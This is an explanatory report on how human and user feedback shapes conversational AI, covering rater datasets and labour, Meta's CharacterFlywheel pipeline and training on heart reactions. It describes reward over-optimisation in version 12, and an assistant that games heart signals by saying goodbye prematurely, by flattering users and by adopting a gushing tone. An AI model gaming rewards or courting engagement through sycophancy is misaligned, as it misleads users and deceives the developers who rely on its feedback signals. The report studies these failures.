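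ESConv, from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng, Demasi and colleagues, 2021), was an attempt to cover the rest of the conversation. Its 1,053 conversations average about 30 messages each. The researchers taught supporters a framework adapted from counselling: explore the problem, comfort the person, then suggest action. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants, about 8%, passed the training. Supporters labelled each message with the technique they were using, such as restating the problem or reflecting a feeling. The people seeking help rated the supporter's messages during the conversation and the intensity of their own emotion before and after it. ESConv is unusual in recording how the recipient felt, though it had no control group.

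*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) recorded a more concrete outcome, the amount people donated. The researchers paired online workers for 1,017 conversations in which one tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay, up to $2, to Save the Children. Participants also completed personality questionnaires, and the researchers labelled the strategies used in 300 of the conversations, which included personal stories, logical appeals and asking for a small donation first. Others can use the data to look for strategies that went along with larger gifts. However, the persuaders had no training in fundraising, so a model that simply copied them would learn to ask for money about as well as an untrained person does.

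Another collection, SPOLIN, drew on improvised comedy (USC Viterbi, 2020). Improvisers practise a technique called "yes, and", in which a performer accepts what a partner has just established and adds to it. Jonathan May and Justin Cho found that perhaps 10% or 11% of lines in film scripts do this, compared with at least 25% in improvisation. They used about 10,000 examples from an improv podcast to train a classifier, which then searched film scripts and subtitles for more. The final collection had over 68,000 pairs of lines, most of them from the scripts.

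For Anthropic's helpfulness data, workers chose between two replies written by a model rather than writing replies for it to imitate. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 of these comparisons. They gathered the first batch with an early model. For the second, they used best-of-n sampling to produce better candidates. For the last, they used models already trained on the earlier feedback and replaced them roughly once a week, so that batch was close to on-policy. The researchers deliberately let workers decide mostly for themselves what counted as helpful, so the model learned from the workers' taste as well as Anthropic's.

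### What has replaced them

A current language model can write a passable support conversation without having trained on ESConv. Researchers now use these older collections mainly as tests, or as examples that a language model uses to generate thousands of similar dialogues. For training, developers rely on their own continuing supply of comparisons and scores, which they seldom publish.

Much of this supply now starts from real conversations instead of invented ones. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI may review conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user changes a setting, while Anthropic reviews those of users who have opted in. OpenAI filters out names and other identifying details, but acknowledges that some sensitive information gets through. In several conversations that contractors reviewed, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential. Real conversations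 are attractive for training because the users have real problems, whereas a worker paid to seem lonely for ten minutes may leave out exactly what a lonely person would say. However, the contractor can't ask the user which reply would have helped.

Speech and video are the exception, because developers still need new human performances for their models to copy. Meta's Seamless Interaction recordings are a large public example, and commercial suppliers now sell similar material to AI companies.

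### Who does the work now

*AI companies want to harvest improv actors' skills* (Field, March 2026) reported that Handshake, which supplies training data to OpenAI and other developers, was recruiting actors, improvisers and sketch performers. Handshake would match them over video and give them a light prompt for an improvised scene. Applicants needed a background in performance and the ability to recognise emotions, express them and shift between them convincingly. The average pay was $74 an hour. The client was "one of the leading AI companies", but the listing didn't name it or specify how it would use the recordings, and Handshake declined to comment. The recordings could teach a voice model how people sound when their mood changes, or test whether a model notices the change.

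Other recordings need no professional skill. Babel Audio advertises $17.50 per recorded hour to people in the United States and Canada for unscripted 15-minute conversations on a topic they choose with their partner. The wording suggests that waiting for a partner is unpaid. In a second advert, the company asks for emotionally rich five-minute video conversations that should feel like meeting someone new. Lapowsky's *AI* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report on lawyers, comedians and others who do this kind of work, opens with a woman called Gina on a video call with a pastor. She told him about her break-ups, her childhood trauma and her relationship with her father, who was permanently changed by fighting in the Vietnam War. He asked questions and suggested some self-care, perhaps a spa day, and the quality of his advice surprised her. Such sessions therefore capture at least some real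 disclosure, even though both people know they are being paid to talk.

Judging text tends to pay more than casual conversation. One contractor on Project Lily put the rate at over $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia. The recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of the reviewers, and Mercor, which hires people for AI training, handles the payments. Google also gets raters through outside firms, including Accenture, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Some trainers are journalists. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes a recent graduate the platform Outlier approached, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes another who became a trainer for xAI's Grok after months of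 looking for a media job.

The hourly rates give an incomplete picture of what people earn because, according to Field, starting pay often falls soon after a worker signs up and tasks can vanish at any moment. In her Longreads account (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being interviewed by AI, then hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as it can when projects change. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing firms that manage this work. The turnover also matters for the model, because people who stay for a few weeks have little time to absorb a guideline. Even those who stay longer may struggle, since the Lily contractor described instructions that changed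 often and sometimes contradicted one another.

### Shortcuts and sabotage

Some raters have a chatbot do the judging for them. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost their positions for it. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst.

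OpenAI's projects use a second layer of contractors to check the work of the first. An internal document that Cox obtained bans these reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would help cheaters avoid detection. This rule also leaves an honest rater who works quickly with little information to use in an appeal.

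Nobody has published how much of OpenAI's data this affects. In an earlier study of a different setting, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of the 44 online workers in a small experiment had used a language model to summarise medical research. Workers have more reason to use a model for summarising text than for choosing between two replies.

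The damage depends on the kind of shortcut. In the earlier example of the grieving user, 69% of honest raters prefer the condolences (reply A) to the stages of grief (reply B). If a fifth of the raters choose at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 65%. It falls by the same amount if a tenth reverse their honest choice, so one rater who does this causes as much harm as two who choose at random. In both cases, A still wins, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.63. If a fifth of the raters instead consult the same chatbot and it always picks B, A's share drops to 55% and the gap to about 0.21. Random errors weaken the signal, which a developer can partly make up for with more data. More data collected in the same way won't remove shared errors, which pull the reward model towards the chatbot's choices.

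Boredom seems to be part of the cause. The contractor who showed Cox a termination letter had felt "no joy in the work" and had wanted "a little boost". But the best study of long-term fatigue, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna, Fei-Fei and Bernstein, 2017), found that the quality of each person's work hardly changed when online workers repeated the same tasks for weeks or months. It examined nine million annotations, and each worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their later quality. These were mostly short tasks about images, done before workers could use chatbots to do them, so the result may not apply to someone who reads strangers' confessions all day. Still, it suggests that choosing raters carefully at the start matters more than watching for tiredness later.

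### Whose manners the model learns

Careful raters also disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test that partly measured how well they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that these contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, who didn't select workers for agreement, found that Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Choosing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement.

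Low agreement between raters doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless. If every rater has a 69% chance of preferring the condolences, two of them will agree only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). Selecting raters who agree with the researchers raises the agreement rate, but can do so by excluding people with different ideas of tact.

Expertise makes judgements more consistent. In *When large language models are reliable for judging empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth, Yang and colleagues (2025) had experts and online workers use four published frameworks to judge empathy in 200 real conversations where one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. The experts agreed with one another more reliably than the online workers did, though less so on the vaguer parts of the frameworks. A model trained on the workers' scores would therefore learn from a noisier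 measure of empathy. Experts can still agree and be wrong, because those who share a training may share its blind spots, and neither group included the people who had the problems. Raters of all kinds also tend to favour replies that agree with them.

The effects of culture are harder to isolate. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different groups. After training on human feedback, OpenAI's models moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people, and the researchers noted that these groups resembled the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper. The contractors' own views may have caused the shift, but so could the instructions OpenAI gave them. The study also measured opinions, which can reflect a different group from the one a model's manners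 resemble.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether the choice of raters matters. It links 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models to the backgrounds of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The ranking of the models changed when the researchers sampled different groups of participants. A company that used these ratings to choose a chatbot could therefore choose a different one depending on whom it asked.

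Hiring a wider range of raters only partly solves the problem. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli, Jusko and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models did. Comparison data can't capture a preference that neither reply satisfies. If a rater finds effusive sympathy embarrassing and both replies are effusive, she still has to pick one, and the comparison won't show that she wanted a plain answer. The researchers therefore deliberately generated candidate replies that differed from one another, and used this method to collect almost 200,000 comparisons, which they released publicly.

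## How are ratings turned into a more engaging chat partner?

Few companies publish how they use ratings, but Meta has. Nie and colleagues' account of CharacterFlywheel, released in March 2026, covers 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta built between January 2024 and April 2025, including one that made the product worse.

The model plays the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In July 2024, Meta began giving users in the United States access to AI Studio, where they could write a character's name, personality and tone (Meta, 2024). Early characters included a dog that gives positive affirmations and a stress ball that helps people through a bad day at work. In August 2026, Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, but the existing ones continue on newer models.

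Nie and colleagues prioritised engagement over usefulness. Nobody can measure engagement until people have used a model, and a proper test takes a week and involves a share of the product's users. Training needs an immediate estimate of how good each reply is, so Meta used reward models trained on raters' judgements.

### From conversations to a new version

Each round started with recent conversations. Some came from the public, and others from internal sessions in which staff and outside experts chatted with the characters, sometimes in a mildly adversarial way. Automatic checks screened the public conversations for safety problems and identifying details before anyone annotated them.

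Raters judged replies in two settings. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation and compared possible replies to its last message. In live annotation, they chatted with the character and compared two replies at every turn. Raters mainly judged how engaging a reply was, but they also marked replies that broke the character's instructions and rewrote some of them. For example, if a user has created a gruff sea captain, a bubbly reply might be pleasant to read but wrong for the character.

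Meta trained two kinds of reward model on these judgements. A pointwise model gives each reply its own score, as in the earlier example of the grieving user. A pairwise model compares two replies and predicts which one a rater would choose.

The next step was rejection sampling. For each conversation, the developers picked the most suitable of several chat models and used it to generate a batch of replies. The reward model scored them, and the best one became a training example if its score passed a fixed threshold. The threshold matters because even the best reply in a batch may be dull. The public only talked to models with 70 billion weights, but the models used to generate replies included larger ones with 405 billion, so the public model could learn from a more capable model's replies.

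Meta then used supervised fine-tuning to train the chat model, starting from Llama 3.1, to copy the winning replies. The developers mixed in examples about safety, image generation and web search, along with some of the original Llama training data to preserve general ability. After fine-tuning, they applied a small amount of direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a quick fix for urgent safety or style problems. DPO adjusts a chat model using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

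In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model received the beginning of a real conversation and learned to improve only the next reply. Meta first used an online form of DPO but eventually settled on a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same message and training favours those that score above the group's average. If three replies score 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.8, so the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. In a randomised test of two models that differed only in training method, engagement breadth was 1.52% higher with GRPO than with online DPO, probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies.

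Meta also had to choose the practice conversations carefully. A common approach is to select those where the model's replies score low, on the assumption that they are difficult. But the reward model systematically gave lower scores in longer conversations, regardless of reply quality, so this approach produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Meta switched to conversations where the model's replies to the same message varied widely in score. The model can learn little from comparing replies that score about the same, but a wide spread means it can already write a much better reply than it often does.

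### How Meta tested each version

Before a release, raters chatted with the new and old models side by side. At each turn they chose the better of two replies, but the software continued the conversation with one picked at random. If it had always used the chosen reply, the model that won the early turns would have shaped the rest of the conversation, giving it an advantage in later turns.

In the decisive test, Meta typically gave the new model to a random 10% of public users and the current model to another 10%, then compared the two groups after seven days. Breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth reflects how much the active users used them.

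Nie and colleagues report breadth and depth as percentage changes relative to the group with the current model. If people in that group averaged 2 active days out of 7, an 8.8% rise in breadth would mean about 2.18 days. If active users averaged 50 messages, a 19.4% rise in depth would mean about 60.

The table gives the results for the eight versions that Meta released after the launch, with approximate margins of error. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first on conversations with the public and then on internal ones.

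| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, public | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.38% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.73% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.09% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.47% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
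| 12 (November) | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.12% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.41% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, all but version 12. They include version 8, although both of its changes are within the margin of error. Six versions clearly improved at least one measure, and four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly improved both. The process usually worked even by this stricter count, and the largest gains are far too large to be due to chance.

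Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, matching the version's entire gain. In version 10, the model could also decide to send a picture without being asked. Nie and colleagues describe these unrequested pictures as the main driver of engagement in that version, though it included other improvements too.

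The fairest evidence about training comes from tests that changed one factor at a time. In one test, Meta used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth than the second. This is consistent with the earlier argument for on-policy data, which include people's reactions to the model's current behavior.

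Later versions also stayed in character better. In chats with internal users and experts, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, as judged by a language model. On a broader set of conversations, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all the versions.

### How well the reward models predicted people's choices

All of this depended on reward models that were only moderately accurate. By the end of December 2024, the latest pointwise model correctly predicted the rater's choice 74.6% of the time in static annotation and 65.0% in live annotation, compared with 50% for guessing. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations are harder to predict because they are more dynamic. It may also matter that a live rater knows what she meant by her last message and what she hoped to hear, while a static rater, like the reward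 model, has only the transcript.

This result is awkward because live raters resemble real users more than transcript readers do. A developer who checked the reward model only against ratings of transcripts would overestimate how well it predicts people's reactions.

The reward models also went out of date. The November 2024 model scored 61.9% on the next batch of static judgements and 54.6% on the next batch of live ones, the latter little better than guessing. Its successor, which was trained on those batches, scored 74.2% and 66.9%. On older batches, though, it scored hardly any better than its predecessors, so the new judgements had not made it better at predicting preferences in general. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. The company therefore kept paying for new judgements partly to keep up with changes in its own product.

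Some of the apparent inaccuracy came from the raters. To estimate how much, the researchers had three people judge each pair of replies in a sample from public conversations, then compared reward models trained on these judgements with one that had not learned from them. When they tested the pointwise models against a single rater's choice, training barely changed accuracy, which went from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%.

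The second test is more sensitive because it contains less noise. Suppose each rater has a 69% chance of preferring reply A. A reward model that correctly picks A will match a single rater 69% of the time. All three raters will agree on A in about 33% of cases (0.69³) and on B in about 3% (0.31³), so when they do agree, the same reward model will match them about 92% of the time.

Agreement among raters mattered much less for training. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous judgements, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out over many examples. A company can therefore pay for one judgement per pair for training and three only for testing. However, a test limited to unanimous judgements would leave out the 64% of cases in the example where the three raters disagree. It can show that a reward model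 has learned what nearly everyone likes, but not how it handles matters of taste.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was the best model yet by the reward model's scores. On conversations with the public, its replies scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. When those users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards kinds of reply that were rare in the reward model's training data and that it therefore scored unreliably. One warning sign was that, on the internal conversations, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. An improvement in conversational skill should have shown up there too, but the chat model had adapted too closely to the conversations the reward model was trained on.

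The developers also noticed that version 12 used too many emojis, which made it seem formulaic, so they changed the instructions to raters and the mix of training data. Nie and colleagues describe a spike in emojis in versions 11 and 12, but one of their tables shows emojis in 20.2% of version 10's replies and only 16.7% of version 12's.

Meta afterwards limited how often a reward model should score a new version above the old one, with an ideal win rate of 60% and a maximum of 65%. It now treats a higher rate, or a wide gap between the rates for public and internal conversations, as a sign of trouble. Real progress between two versions a month or two apart tends to be modest. In the side-by-side chats before launch, human raters preferred each new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates were between 53.6% and 57.6%. If the reward model's win rate is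 suddenly much higher, the model is probably rewarding something that people won't notice or don't want.

The evidence for the exact limit is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but their own figures show a win rate of 68.1% on public conversations for version 14, which produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, and was among the most successful. The gap between the two kinds of conversation separates the one failure, version 12, from the successes more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But any such rule is a guess, because only one version failed.

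Meta has since tried to predict the results of its randomised tests more directly. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a general assistant rather than the social characters. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours of a session, and used it to score each candidate model's replies to 4,832 fixed conversations. On its own, the score predicted a clear change in the opposite direction to the real one in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The researchers then used the results of past experiments to convert the scores into predicted changes in engagement, and the combined method made no such errors. It worked best when the two models differed in overall capability, and less well for the finer comparisons that developers often need to make. Li and colleagues recommend using the method to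 choose which models to test, but still relying on randomised experiments to choose which to release.

### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-ups

The reactions of millions of users may be a more direct guide to what pleases them than the judgments of paid raters. Meta trained models to predict two of these reactions, a thumbs-up and a further message. Their rankings of the versions mostly matched the reward model's. But their scores also rose from version 7 through version 12, so they would not have prevented that failure.

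Nie and colleagues found several biases that made these signals unsafe for reinforcement learning. For example, people tend not to reward useful questions. Someone who asks a character to help write a birthday message may not rate the question "What's she like?" but then give a thumbs-up to the finished verse, which is only good because of that question. A model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to skip the question and write something long immediately.

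People also tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when both sides are thanking each other and saying goodnight. The prediction model therefore learned to give flattery high scores, and a chat model trained on those scores could become sycophantic.

Other errors came from the context of the reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs greatly between activities, for example romantic role play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation. A user's mood may lead them to approve of a mediocre reply or ignore a good one.

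Meta kept the signals as extra scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling. This method only selects among replies the model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning would have kept changing the model toward replies that score well because of the signals' biases. Meta has separately studied heart reactions, which raise some of the same problems.

### How the model picked up emojis

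One experiment showed that a model's bad habit can grow without being rewarded. The developers wanted to reduce emojis, so they removed all emojis from each reply before the reward model scored it. A reply with five emojis would receive the same score as an identical reply with none. Yet over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the chat model's emojis to the conversations it practised on. A language model continues in the style of the preceding text, and the earlier turns of those conversations contained emojis, which were removed from the reward model's input but not from the chat model's. The reward model may also have given higher scores to excited wording, with emojis coming along as a side effect. Removing emojis from the scoring wouldn't prevent that, and the experiment can't separate the two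 explanations.

Meta responded by cleaning up the practice conversations as well as the scoring. It also targeted stock phrases such as "OMG", which appeared in 4.1% of replies, and "mind blown", which appeared in 3.2%. A program that removed such phrases from the training data reduced their live use by 60%. Matching another person's style is part of getting on with them, but here the model was often matching its own, and each round of training on its own conversations could strengthen its existing mannerisms.

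The reward model was biased towards English replies even when the user had written in Hindi, so the chat model often answered in the wrong language. The developers collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added fine-tuning examples based on failures in live use. On a set of difficult examples, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### What happened to mathematics and coding

Training a model to be a more engaging chat partner made it worse at some other tasks. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. The gaps were much smaller on school-level arithmetic (92.3% against 95.1%) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (79.5% against 83.6%).

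Some scores had recovered by version 14, with MATH up to 58.7% and MMLU slightly above the original Llama's level, but MBPP had fallen further, to 55.8%. Few people ask a companion chatbot to write Python, so Meta may have considered this acceptable. The drop in coding ability would matter more in a general assistant, where the same person might want sympathy one moment and help with a spreadsheet the next.

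### Is an engaging chatbot building rapport?

Users will probably return to a character that builds rapport by remembering what they said, responding to their mood and staying true to its personality. The improvement in following characters' instructions fits rapport as an explanation, but people would also return for free pictures or a flirtatious story. The published tests can't separate these reasons, and the raters who judged engagement were not the users.

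An average also doesn't show which users are sending more messages. Suppose 100 active users send 50 messages each in a week. A 19.4% rise in depth adds 970 messages, which could mean about ten more from everyone or 97 more from each of ten people. The first might mean the conversation partner is better, while the second could mean a few people are losing sleep. Nie and colleagues report safety checks at many stages, but no measure of loneliness, mood, sleep or time spent with other people.

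An experiment with a version of Llama 3.1 the same size as Meta's public model suggests that these omissions matter. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At its warmest, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user's life, while at its coldest it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

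In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the month, people also felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions, but that feeling faded faster than it did with the distant versions. Sadness at the end of the conversations grew, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Those who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

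If people want to keep using a chatbot even as they enjoy it less and feel less understood, engagement could rise while rapport declines. A seven-day test would record the early appeal and miss much of the later decline. Kirk and colleagues did not test this directly, because their participants had agreed to chat every weekday instead of choosing when to return. They also used a different method from Meta's to make the model warmer. The comparison is still relevant because the share of Meta's replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8.

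The month of conversations did little to improve people's wellbeing. Participants with the warmer versions finished with the same emotional health as those with the distant ones, and any difference in social connection was too small to detect. People felt slightly better immediately after talking with the warmer versions, but this effect weakened over the month. Individual responses varied, and 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking the model less.

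Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less interaction with other people. But unhappy people may also turn to chatbots because they already have less company, so the link alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm. In *Cruel companionship* (2025), Muldoon and Parke go further, arguing that some companion products deepen dependence by design while their makers advertise meaningful connection. They call this tension the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Children are a particular concern. In January 2026, a week before a trial over its apps' harms to children, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters (The Independent, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*).

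Like the tests, the ratings capture only short-term effects. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for wellbeing, points out that a rater who compares two replies in one session will tend to favour immediate comfort and smooth conversation. The rater may judge a reply that disagrees with the user to be worse, even if the disagreement would help the user a month later.

Developers can use the same method to train for outcomes other than engagement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that learns from a combination of user behaviours, including signs of therapeutic progress and of a relationship, so that it is not rewarded for keeping users alone. Its developers also tracked signs of distress during their randomised test, which they would have stopped if distress or complaints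 had risen.

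## What do systems learn from their users' reactions?

Users know what they wanted from a reply, while paid raters often have to guess. Users also react for free, and there are far more of them than any company could hire as raters. Researchers began training conversational programs on users' reactions two decades before ChatGPT.

### Early attempts

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a program that joined conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Cobot could choose among actions such as proposing a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also treated gestures such as hugs as feedback. In five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about twelve each, and it learned different preferences for some users.

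Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, picked up language from the people who wrote to it, with no measure of whether their messages were good examples to learn from. Within a day, a group of users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of the abuse came from a command that made Tay repeat a user's words, which involves no learning.

Microsoft's companion chatbot XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, used continued conversation as its feedback signal. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the designers tried to maximise the average number of turns per session, which reached 23. Meta later used related engagement measures for its characters.

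For *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated from the user's words how satisfied they were with its last reply. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored their message as an example of what a person would say at that point. If the user seemed annoyed, it asked what it should have said and stored the answer. Training on these examples made the chatbot better at picking suitable replies, even when it already had a large set of ordinary conversations to learn from.

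Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chatbot on recorded conversations, using rewards calculated from cues such as positive sentiment and typed laughter. The chatbot did not try out new behaviour on people as it learned. In a test with 80 users, it received better ratings than chatbots trained with earlier methods of this kind.

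BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot that Meta released in 2022, let users rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and asked for a reason after a thumbs-down. Some users were helpful teachers, while others tried to trick it into toxic replies, as Tay's users had done. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) presents ways to learn from the helpful users but not the others. People preferred the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, to the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult situations.

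### Predicting which replies will get a heart

Meta later tried the idea on a much larger product, its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it was associated with return visits. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for first-day use, but people who like sending hearts may also be more likely to return to apps, so the link doesn't show that earning a heart brings anyone back.

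The researchers then trained a reward model on one million examples. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% because, at the natural rate, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

A heart applies to a single reply, while a rater compares two replies to the same message. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than one trained on the full pairs. The test was easier than real use because a worker had judged every pair, whereas a missing heart may mean that the reply was bad or that the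 user never sends hearts.

The finished reward model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Some of this success may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are more common in emotional chats. A second test avoided that problem by having ten earlier versions of the assistant reply to the same 10,000 messages. The versions' average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta had tested those versions on the public. But the reward model had learned mainly about tone. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

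### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained the assistant with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. During training, the assistant wrote four replies at a time and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

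| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per 1,000 replies | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from roughly 1.0 to 1.28 hearts per thousand replies, or one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. Yet training on the reactions of the few people who send hearts changed the assistant's manner for everyone.

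The larger effect is unlikely to be chance, because its margin of error runs from 0.19 to 0.37 extra hearts per thousand. The moderate version's margin runs from 0.007 to 0.19, which only just excludes zero. Both calculations treat every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many messages and hearts. The true margins are therefore probably wider, and the moderate version's gain is less certain than it looks.

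The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks. For example, when a user expressed thanks, the baseline's reply included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while the moderate version's included a wish for a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. Replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

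Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scores 0.25 points lower on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, sigmoid(0.25) ≈ 0.56, so a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. On average, the loss is real but smaller than "16%" suggests.

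The assistant also learned to say goodbye, because users often send a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version started to end conversations before the user had finished. It responded to gibberish with a goodbye, and did so again when the user typed more. This is reward hacking, because goodbyes had correlated with hearts without being what users liked. Nie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in thumbs-ups, which was one of the reasons they kept user signals out of direct reinforcement learning for Meta's characters.

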